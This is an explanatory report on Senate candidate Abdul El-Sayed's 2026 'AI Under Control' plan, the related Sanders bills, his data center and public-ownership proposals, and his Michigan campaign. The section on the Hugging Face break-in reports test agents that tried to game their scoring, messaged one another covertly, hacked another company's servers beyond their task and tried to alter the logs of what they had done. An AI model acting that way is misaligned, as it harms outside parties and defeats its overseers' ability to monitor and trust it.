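# Abdul El-Sayed's "AI Under Control" plan for regulating artificial intelligence

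## The candidate, the plan and the terms it uses

On 13 October 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, then the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, published a plan for regulating artificial intelligence, *AI Under Control*, which Avachat (2026) posted on the campaign's website. El-Sayed calls for a pause, meaning a legal halt to training and releasing the most powerful AI systems, and for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans across most intellectual tasks. Developers would need a working "kill switch" for their systems. A new cabinet-level agency would inspect laboratories and could block releases. A company whose AI escaped a test or deceived its testers would have 24 hours to alert the government. El-Sayed also wants to protect whistleblowers, as Common Dreams reported in *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* (2026).

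Three weeks later El-Sayed won the election, as the Associated Press reported in *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race* (2026). He takes his seat on 3 January 2027. His October plan adds to "AI Under Democracy", his June platform on who should own and control AI companies. It also builds on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

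### From public health to the Senate

El-Sayed is an epidemiologist, someone who studies how and why illness spreads through populations. He was born near Detroit in 1984 to Egyptian immigrants. He studied at the University of Michigan, then earned a doctorate in public health at Oxford and a medical degree at Columbia University, where he later taught. He did not do the residency that doctors need for a license, so he has never practiced as a licensed physician. His training shows in the AI plan, where he wants developers to have to prove that their systems are safe and compares this with the way the government treats new drugs.

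El-Sayed has run two local health departments. In 2015 Detroit's mayor appointed him to rebuild the city's department, after a nonprofit had taken over its work during the city's bankruptcy. While there he fought a Marathon Petroleum refinery over its plans to emit more sulfur dioxide, and the dispute ended with lower overall emissions. That dispute is probably the part of his record most like the AI plan, which also involves public officials pressuring large companies over dangers to other people. He left in 2017 to run for governor and lost the 2018 Democratic primary to Gretchen Whitmer with about 30% of the vote. From 2023 to 2025 he directed the health department of Wayne County, which includes Detroit.

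Rogers, the Republican whom El-Sayed defeated, argued during the campaign that this record was thin, with big promises and little follow-through. Gibbons (2026), in *Abdul El-Sayed under the microscope*, reviewed the record for the news site Bridge Michigan and found evidence for and against this criticism. Programs that El-Sayed started, such as free glasses for schoolchildren and free distribution of the overdose drug Narcan, still run. His program to pay off medical debt in Wayne County had cleared more than $95 million for over 100,000 residents by September 2026, about a seventh of the $700 million he promised. This record is only a loose guide to what he could achieve on AI, because a health director can start and run a program, while a new senator has one vote in a hundred.

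El-Sayed is on the left of the Democratic Party. *Democrat Abdul El-Sayed defeats Republican Mike Rogers in key Michigan Senate race* (NPR, 2026) describes him as an antiestablishment candidate. He spoke for Sanders at events during the 2020 presidential campaign and co-wrote a book on Medicare for All, the proposal to give every American government health insurance. He rejects the word "socialist" and calls himself a capitalist. Much of his campaign was about the power of the very rich. *Meet Abdul* (Abdul for U.S. Senate), the campaign's biography of him, promised a government that would not work for Elon Musk or Donald Trump. In the AI plan, El-Sayed likewise objects to leaving the technology's safety to the whims of a few billionaires in California.

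El-Sayed's campaign focused less on AI than on the three priorities listed on its website: money in politics, the cost of living and Medicare for All. After the election, he offered to let President Trump put his own name on a universal health plan if Trump would pass it, as Guillen (2026) reported in *Abdul El-Sayed's Senate victory sparks national buzz*. Because health care comes first for El-Sayed, he may push less hard on AI.

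The seat came open because Gary Peters, the Democrat who held it, decided not to run again. El-Sayed entered the race in April 2025. A six-year term would keep him in the Senate until January 2033, four years past the end of Trump's presidency, which matters because Trump would be very unlikely to sign the plan into law.

### What a campaign platform can and cannot do

A campaign platform states what a candidate will work for. It has no legal force, though voters may hold the candidate to it. It also lacks nearly all the details that make a law usable, such as definitions a court could apply, amounts of money, penalties and dates. For example, El-Sayed would freeze "the most powerful AI systems". A general reader knows roughly what that means, but a company might not be able to tell whether the freeze would cover a model it plans to train.

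El-Sayed's plan builds on the Sanders and Casar bill and, in his words, goes further where it stops. The bill is a step closer to law, because the parts of the plan that go beyond it still have to be written as legislation. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sanders's office, lists the bill's penalties as up to 20 years in prison for people who violate its bans or try to get around them, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

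A senator introduces a bill in the Senate, or a representative introduces one in the House, and it goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it on, but most bills go no further because the committee never acts on them. A bill that gets out of committee needs time on the floor, which the majority party's leaders largely control. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 of 100 votes, so a party with a bare majority usually needs votes from the other side. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

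AI bills were stalling at several of these points in 2026. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no AI bill far enough along to get a vote, Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By late September, the only measure that could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on AI's effect on electricity bills, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026). A bill that passes Congress can still be vetoed, and Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law from the new Congress has to get past an administration that wants a light touch. Londono, who writes for the libertarian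 Cato Institute, welcomes this obstacle, but supporters of stricter regulation would face it too.

Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, and the present Congress ends on the day El-Sayed takes office. He will therefore never vote on the 2026 version of the Sanders and Casar bill, which its sponsors will have to reintroduce.

Parts of the plan could still pass separately. Congress often attaches one piece of a larger proposal to a bill it has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, already have a bill supporting one part of El-Sayed's plan, a kill switch for powerful AI systems. Even without passing legislation, a single senator can question officials at hearings, hold up nominations and demand documents.

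### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, unlike a program that does one job, such as reading X-rays. One example is Claude Fable 5, which the company Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. It could write software, summarize a contract or explain a disease, and it was among the strongest models anyone could use at the time.

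The phrase "at a given time" makes the term awkward in law, because the frontier moves every few months and a law that named particular models would soon be out of date. The Trump administration uses its own term, "covered frontier models", in a framework that it reportedly finished in early August 2026 but did not publish, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

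Lawmakers who want a clearer threshold usually use compute, the computing power that goes into training or running a model, because a company can measure it and can estimate it before training begins. According to Lieu's office, the Lieu and Moran bill would generally cover systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

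A dollar threshold exempts increasingly powerful models as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a company rents 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each and trains a model for 100 days. This costs $96 million, just under the dollar threshold. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the training run uses about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is also under California's threshold. If chips become two and a half times as fast at the same rent, the same run still costs $96 million but uses about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, so California's law applies. Counting operations fixes that problem, but neither unit measures what a model can do, and a developer with better training methods can get a more capable model out of the same compute.

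### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running programs or using websites. If someone asks how to get to Chicago by train, a chatbot explains how, while an agent can also open the railway's website, pick a train and pay for the ticket. The same underlying model can do both jobs, depending on the access that people give it. Lieu described the shift as "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions".

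An AI agent's mistake can do harm directly, while a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if a person acts on it. Many agents can also work at once, when nobody is watching. El-Sayed opens his plan with cases from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents got into computer systems without permission, and the plan's measures on shutdown and breach reporting mostly concern agents.

### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

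Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans across most intellectual tasks. A chess program does not qualify, even though it beats every human at chess, because it can do nothing else. A system could be bad at some tasks, such as writing jokes, and still be superintelligent if it did better than the best people at chemistry, law, engineering, negotiation and military planning.

Bills and platforms define superintelligence differently. El-Sayed's ban would cover any AI that "outthinks humans across most tasks or could escape human control". The second condition is much broader than the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, because a program does not have to be highly intelligent to escape human control. The Morris worm of 1988, a short piece of code with no intelligence, spread across the early internet far faster than its author had intended. Depending on how a court read "could", El-Sayed's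 ban might cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI model does the research that produces its successor, which is better at research and produces the next model in turn. For example, each model might design the experiments, write the code and check the results. El-Sayed wants to ban this as well, because he sees it as how superintelligence could arrive without the public knowing.

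Simple arithmetic shows why people worry about the speed. Suppose the first round takes twelve months and each new model does the next round in half the time. The rounds then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. Their total never passes 24 months, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. But this result depends on each round taking half as long as the last. Training takes time however clever the researcher is, chips are scarce, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case the rounds stop shrinking and progress stays gradual.

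It is also hard to say where ordinary work ends and recursive work begins. A programmer who lets an AI model fix errors in training code is using AI to build AI, but a person still decides what to try next. At the other extreme, that decision is left entirely to the model. A company's practices can fall anywhere between the two, and outsiders cannot easily see where. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Enforcing a ban would require at least that much information.

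### Federal law in autumn 2026

Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test a frontier model before releasing it, report dangerous behavior or keep the means to shut a system down. General laws on hacking, fraud and exports applied to AI companies. The other federal measures came from the White House. In June, Trump issued an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models, and the government abruptly barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, an episode that the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called chaotic. The unpublished August framework was officially voluntary, though the Center for American Progress argues that it worked as a licensing system in practice. The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in September were also voluntary. The federal government could evidently act against a model when it wanted to, but developers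 had no public rule setting out their obligations in advance.

Some states had gone further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the way California carries out SB 53 will affect AI policy across the country and abroad. The broadest bipartisan AI bill before Congress that autumn, from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years.

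## January to August 2026: data centers, public ownership and the primary

El-Sayed made his first AI proposal in January 2026, when he published conditions for companies that want to build data centers in Michigan communities. A data center is a warehouse of computers that trains and runs AI models. Developers had proposed at least 16 in the state over the previous year, according to The 'Gander's *Abdul El-Sayed releases plan to rein in data center expansion in Michigan*. One of them, in Saline Township near Ann Arbor, would draw 1.4 gigawatts of electricity, which El-Sayed's campaign said was more than the city of Detroit uses.

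### The terms of engagement for data centers

Abdul for Senate's *Terms of Engagement for Data Centers* (2026) lists eight conditions. The one most likely to matter to households is that data centers must pay for their own energy demand. When a utility builds a power plant or transmission line for a big new customer, it normally recovers the cost through its rates, so other customers pay part of it unless regulators charge the new customer separately. Households can also end up paying for a plant nobody needs if the data center closes early. El-Sayed would bar companies from passing on these costs, and he wants data center revenue to pay for a more reliable grid.

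He would also require closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water instead of letting it evaporate. This uses much less water but usually more electricity, which makes the first condition more important. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that people at a hearing on the Saline project's wetlands permit raised concerns about pollution from closed-loop systems.

Communities would get "a meaningful say" in whether a project goes ahead and in what the company gives them in return. This is weaker than a veto, since a township board could listen to residents and still approve the project. Other conditions would penalize companies that don't create the jobs they promise, and would stop utilities from using data centers to get around clean energy laws. Michigan's climate law lets fossil fuel plants keep running if the state is short of generating capacity, and data centers could cause that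 shortage.

El-Sayed told Planet Detroit that he meant the terms as a guide for local decisions and federal legislation. A senator has limited power over data centers, because state regulators set the rates that households pay and local governments control zoning. Congress could set national minimum standards, but El-Sayed thought he was unlikely to get a data center law passed until Trump left office.

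He was also slower than Sanders to call for a halt to construction. Sanders wanted a nationwide moratorium (Common Dreams, *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs'*). In June El-Sayed told Bridge Michigan that rich companies would keep chasing projects even under a moratorium, and that communities needed minimum federal protections. He later called for local and state moratoria until his terms were in place (Grabien, *Abdul El-Sayed on Data Centers*). By then the Saline project was part of his campaign, and he held a rally in front of the site two months after OpenAI and Oracle broke ground there (Keith 2026, *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*).

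### What "AI Under Democracy" would change

El-Sayed had focused on where AI companies build. On 29 June he released a platform, Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm*, and the most radical of its 22 proposals concern who owns and controls those companies. Some of the proposals, on independent testing, AI that builds AI and incident reporting, reappear in the October plan.

The plan would require every frontier AI company to become a public benefit corporation, which is legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. This would change less than it seems to, because Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm already have that status, and under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, only shareholders with a big enough stake can sue a company for neglecting its public purpose. El-Sayed would also add "First, do no harm" to the charters as an operating standard.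 Doctors know the phrase well but still prescribe drugs with serious side effects when the benefits are larger, and he doesn't explain how a board should weigh harms against benefits.

Control of the board is a much bigger change. El-Sayed wants the public to appoint or elect "50%+1" of the seats at each frontier company, which means five on a board of nine. Those five could outvote the other four on whether to release a model or replace the chief executive. They could not work for a major tech company afterwards. El-Sayed does not say who would appoint them, or who would vote if the public elected them. Members picked by the president would behave very differently from members picked by voters.

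He would also make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta divest their controlling interests in companies that develop frontier AI. He objects that Google has a major stake in Anthropic, Microsoft is embedded in OpenAI, and Amazon has billions in both. But a large stake is not necessarily a controlling one. Microsoft held a little over a quarter of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025. The rule might not cover a stake like that, but might force Google and Meta to spin off the AI laboratories they own outright.

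The economic proposals start with public ownership of half of the largest AI companies, which would fund a yearly payment to every American. An "automation levy" would charge businesses for the workers that AI replaces and fund free education, longer unemployment benefits, small-business loans and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. The platform gives no rate for the levy, and the number of workers replaced would be hard to measure. If a call center adopts AI and handles twice as many calls with the same staff, it has laid off nobody but may have avoided hiring a hundred people. A tax on layoffs would miss this, and a tax on avoided hiring would require the government to estimate how many people the company would otherwise have hired.

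El-Sayed would also ban AI from denying medical care, firing weapons autonomously, conducting surveillance without a warrant, replacing human oversight in life-or-death decisions, or hiring and firing people. A company could get around some of these rules by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. The life-or-death rule might also prohibit things he presumably wants to allow, such as a car that brakes before the driver can react.

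El-Sayed's June platform already included the idea of a pause, but as part of an international treaty. The treaty would apply above a set amount of compute and include the power to pause dangerous development.

### How much control the public has in his precedents

El-Sayed argues that public board seats are nothing new and cites three precedents. The public has real power in all three, but gets it in different ways, and none is quite what he proposes.

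El-Sayed writes that Norway holds board seats in Equinor, its giant energy company, and not just stock, but its power comes from the stock. The Norwegian state owns 67% of the shares, which gives it a decisive vote at shareholder meetings. Shareholders elect two thirds of an assembly, employees elect the rest, and the assembly chooses the board. Government ministers don't sit on the board. Norway founded the company as Statoil in 1972 and sold part of it to private investors in 2001, so it never had to take shares from anyone.

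American utility commissions regulate from outside, without owning shares or filling board seats. They have strong control over a few decisions, such as rate increases, which generally need their approval, and the company's managers make the rest. This works partly because the electricity industry changes slowly. A commission can spend most of a year on a rate case, while an AI company may release several models in that time.

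The Federal Reserve example is the weakest. Each of the Fed's twelve regional banks has nine directors. Commercial banks elect six, including three who are supposed to represent the public, and the Fed's governors in Washington appoint the other three, also to represent the public. These directors oversee parts of the central bank, not private companies. The arrangement limits private banks' influence over a public institution, whereas El-Sayed wants public influence over private companies.

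Equinor comes closest, and it suggests that a government should own most of any company it wants to control. El-Sayed relies on Sanders for that part of the platform.

### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. Alaska built one from oil revenue, and the fund paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. On 18 June Sanders introduced a bill to create a national fund out of shares in AI companies.

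The bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate), would require a company to pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock, enough to give the government half of the company. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares and the company would pay no cash, but an investor who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

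The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI models trained with at least 10^25 operations (a tenth of California's threshold). It would cover chipmakers and data center operators as well as the frontier companies that El-Sayed wants to put under public boards. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off the AI part, which is very little time for a company the size of Google.

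A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from lists from the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would appoint representatives to each company's board, and these representatives could put workers or public safety ahead of profit.

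Sanders describes the result as 50% representation for the public. With exactly half the seats, the public could block a decision but could not force one through. El-Sayed's one extra seat would turn that veto into control. Abdul for Senate's press release, *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform*, describes him as the first to propose public control of AI, and on this reading the claim is fair. But the bill may go further than Sanders's description. It directs the commission to win as many seats as its shares allow. In many American companies the candidates with the most votes win, and some shareholders never vote, so an owner with half the shares could often fill the whole board.

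El-Sayed wanted to go beyond public ownership for safety reasons. He told Bridge Michigan to "imagine what happens if the public owns half the stock" but nobody enforces the safety rules and something catastrophic happens. One clause of the bill supports his worry, because it bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. This protects consumers from a government cartel, but it would probably also stop the commission from making two rival companies slow down together, and neither is likely to want to slow down alone. Public ownership in this form is therefore a poor way to bring about a pause.

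### What the dividend would pay

In the press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill sets the annual payout at 5% of the fund's value, which would be $350 billion. Divided among about 340 million people, that is roughly $1,030 each, before the fund's running costs.

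The fund's value is much less certain than the arithmetic. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* valued half of the top seven AI companies at around $2.5 trillion, which gives about $370 a person by the same calculation. The two valuations probably cover different companies, and both would change with the stock market.

The source of the cash is also unclear. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to make its payments, so the obvious source is company dividends, half of which would go to the fund. For the fund to receive $350 billion a year, companies worth $14 trillion would have to pay out $700 billion, and fast-growing companies often pay no dividend at all. The commission could sell shares instead, but it would lose votes each time. El-Sayed promises every American a direct annual dividend, but the bill he bases this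 on doesn't guarantee one. Congress would have to approve the spending, and the bill lets it choose health care, education or housing over checks.

In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, an interviewer asked Sanders how much $1,000 would help, and he replied that public representation on the boards was "the more important point".

### The case against public ownership

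The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Sanders's bill offers shareholders no compensation. He presumably wrote it as a tax because taxes don't normally count as takings, but The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that calling it a tax doesn't exempt it from the clause. Otherwise, the government could take over someone's house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. If the courts agreed with the blog, the government might owe the market value of the shares, which Sanders estimates at $7 trillion, about what the federal government spends in a year.

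Supporters see the bill as an ordinary use of the power to tax. Writers for the LPE Project, who proposed an equity tax before Sanders did, say it would give the public both revenue and a voice inside the companies. Sanders adds the moral argument that the public is collecting what it is owed, because AI companies built their products from books, songs, code and conversations that other people created. That may be a good reason to tax AI companies heavily, but it doesn't answer the legal objection. Sanders's remark that control matters more than the checks probably makes the bill harder to defend as a tax, because it implies that revenue is not the main point. No court has ruled on a tax like this one, but the objection looks strong enough that El-Sayed would need a backup plan.

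Critics also expect the bill to drive investment away. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square warned that it would put American companies at a disadvantage and push them offshore. Part of the damage would come from a rule that whenever a company issues more stock, it must give the fund an equal amount. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) also highlighted this rule. For example, a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, might sell $10 billion of new shares to build a data center. The company would then be worth $110 billion. The new investors would hold $10 billion and the fund would get another $10 billion for free, leaving $90 billion for all the old shares. The private owners' half of those would fall from $50 billion to $45 billion, and they would lose value again whenever the company issued stock to raise money or pay its staff.

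The bill would still treat a company as American if it reincorporated overseas but kept mostly the same shareholders, or kept its management and much of its business in the United States. This would not stop a founder from starting the next AI company in London or Toronto, or from selling the company just before it reached $200 million in receipts. Sanders's office also argues that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses if AI stocks fell. The government would not lose money it had spent on shares, because it would not have paid for them, but the fund and the dividend would both shrink.

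The Cato Institute (2026) blames the Trump administration for opening the way to political control of corporate boards by taking stakes in private companies, with little resistance from Republicans. American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, expects government directors to slow innovation and deprive consumers of new products. The bill has some protections against misuse of the commission's power. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and nobody who had worked for a covered company in the past two years could join. But both lists of nominees would come from leaders of whichever parties controlled the two chambers, so if the bill had passed in 2026, Trump would have chosen the first commissioners from lists written by Republican leaders.

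El-Sayed accepts that public ownership would be too intense for almost any other industry, but he argues that no other industry could "cause human demise" to the same degree. People who think that risk is real may find the cost to investors acceptable, but they still have to explain why political appointees would be more careful than the people they replace.

Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, but reported support for the broader idea of sharing AI profits, including within the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic had each proposed a form of public fund, but neither had offered the government half the seats on its board. Sanders said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "not enthusiastic" about the bill.

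### McMorrow and Stevens on AI

El-Sayed's two main rivals for the Democratic nomination also wanted AI regulation, but not public ownership. Mallory McMorrow, a state senator, had the more detailed plan on safety. In *The Senate Is Sleepwalking into AI Disaster*, she called for independent reviews of frontier models before release and a national AI laboratory, modeled on the ones that oversee nuclear technology, so that the government could do the testing itself. She also wanted to require companies to report dangerous behavior, tighten controls on chip exports, and give people the right to appeal to a human when AI made an important decision about them. Her plan included whistleblower protections, which El-Sayed's June platform lacked but his October plan included.

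On jobs, McMorrow proposed both a "token tax" on companies that use AI and a retraining fund that companies would pay into when they automated jobs, according to Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?*. Tokens are the small chunks of text that AI models process. AI companies already count them to bill customers, so the tax would be far easier to collect than El-Sayed's levy. But the tax would charge a hospital that uses AI to catch errors at the same rate as a firm that uses it to replace its accountants.

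McMorrow called a moratorium "wholly irresponsible and unsophisticated" in a global arms race. Her spokesman objected to El-Sayed's idea of treating AI companies like utilities, saying that utility regulation in Michigan was slow, often unaccountable and "somehow always more expensive". El-Sayed's own complaints about Michigan's utilities may make this objection hard to dismiss. The two were closer on data centers. McMorrow published her own plan in March, and she too wanted the companies to pay for their own energy, although she had voted for tax breaks for large data centers in 2024.

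Haley Stevens, a congresswoman from the Detroit suburbs, was the friendliest of the three toward the industry. She had served on a bipartisan AI task force in the House, supported funding for the federal center that develops AI standards, and pushed a bill to help small businesses adopt AI. Transformer found her largely absent from negotiations on safeguards. She told Bridge Michigan that AI companies should have "real skin in the game" in supporting the tax base, but her main concerns were protecting Michigan jobs and competing with China.

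### The August primary

McMorrow, the candidate with the most developed safety plan, suspended her campaign on 5 July, six days after El-Sayed published his own plan. Ballots had already gone out. A person with direct knowledge told the Associated Press that the biggest factor was a surge of outside spending for Stevens, in a story ABC News carried as *Democrat Mallory McMorrow suspends her Michigan Senate campaign* (2026).

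El-Sayed won the primary on 4 August with 48.5% of the vote to Stevens's 47.6%, a margin of fewer than 14,000 votes out of about 1.5 million. McMorrow, who was still on the ballot, got more than 61,000 votes. When nearly all the votes had been counted, Smart Politics (2026) ranked it as the second-narrowest US Senate primary in Michigan's history.

The result is weak evidence of what Democrats thought about public ownership of AI. Popli (2026) reported in *Abdul El-Sayed Wins Michigan Senate Primary* that the contest was largely about Israel and whether the party should move left. The data center issue may have helped El-Sayed, since it was winning votes for candidates in both parties. The race was close enough that voters angry about the Saline project could have decided the result, but so could voters who cared about Gaza or Medicare for All.

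## July to September 2026: AI agent break-ins and the call for a pause

Just after the August primary, El-Sayed's main answer to the dangers of AI was public ownership, but by 9 September he was calling for a pause. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's computers, and on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone.

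### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents got into its systems while they were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and stay off the internet. But the test's creators had unintentionally included some problems that were impossible to solve, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. Some agents found a way to leave one another messages.

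METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had communicated this way. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

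Judging by the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the problems, but they assumed the scoring program would also check their methods, so they attacked Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without breaking into anything.

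Agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. They also divided the work among hundreds of agents and looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done. This behavior is worrying, although cheating on a test is very different from trying to harm people.

The findings are limited because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and the company could remove confidential details from their report. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the figures of 1,200 and 700 are estimates. However, OpenAI did not pay for the work, and it gave the investigators more than a thousand full records of what individual agents did and wrote.

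OpenAI took about a week to realize that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* summarizes a Reuters account that dates the first evidence a day or two earlier, which is still after Hugging Face's disclosure.

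OpenAI had also missed warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, and saw other agents getting onto the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own account, reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Training may have made the problem worse, because some agents had earned rewards after getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI did not intend, and rewarding a model for a behavior makes it more likely to repeat it.

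The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI's failure to notice the damage matters more to El-Sayed's argument than the damage itself, because the next target could be a hospital or a bank.

Some experts thought that OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology. The agents were running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it is "a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". He is right, and his point weakens the idea that AI has already become uncontrollable, since a more careful company might have prevented the attack. But a company's decision to switch off safeguards is at least as good a reason to regulate it as a rogue machine would be. One of the METR investigators, writing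 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one.

Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their agents had also hacked companies after getting internet access by mistake during tests. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool to block escape attempts, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, but released it on 3 September.

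A ban on new releases would not have prevented the July attack, because the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only internally. El-Sayed's October plan would also freeze training, which might have stopped OpenAI from building that model.

### Coxon's resignation and El-Sayed's change of position

Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he said neither company was acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His main concern was recursive self-improvement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so.

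Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. This timing counts against the suspicion that it was a publicity stunt. Fortune (2026) made the stronger criticism that he had offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples, and had not suggested any legislation.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that people there think AI could kill all humans. OpenAI had published the best evidence of carelessness two weeks earlier, in its own report on the warnings it missed.

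El-Sayed responded the next day in a video, telling voters about Coxon and saying that his June platform did not go far enough, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). Like Sanders, he now wanted a pause. He argued that neither a race against China nor competition between companies could justify building something that might escape human control. In an interview, he called it a "break glass moment", according to the Washington Examiner's *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers’ existential warning in call for AI pause*.

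In June El-Sayed was already telling Bridge Michigan that AI could cause "human demise", although he named more immediate dangers when Abdul for Senate announced the platform: AI could destroy jobs, deny people health care and surveil them. The main change in September was to his proposed remedy. In June he had described a pause as something an international treaty might one day allow. By October he wanted the United States to stop first and write the safety rules during the pause.

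El-Sayed called for a pause in addition to public ownership. At a town hall at Michigan State University on 11 September, he still wanted AI companies to be partly public, with elected or appointed board members, according to Roth (2026), in *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI*. Both measures need a law, but a pause could begin on the day its law took effect, while public ownership would also require transferring shares, choosing directors and waiting for them to learn the business. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe could happen within a few years has good reason to want the faster measure.

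Coxon's post was clearly the trigger, since El-Sayed began his video with it, but he might well have supported a pause anyway. The break-in had been public for seven weeks. El-Sayed had already adopted Sanders' plan for public ownership, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on 3 September Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and repeated his own call for a pause. The election was also eight weeks away, and a subject that few voters had followed was suddenly being widely discussed.

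### Amodei and Altman call for a slower pace

On 12 September, three days after El-Sayed's video, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published a plan to slow AI development. He wanted frontier companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. He also wanted the companies to coordinate, with help from the US and other democratic governments. Those governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He admitted getting China to cooperate would be difficult.

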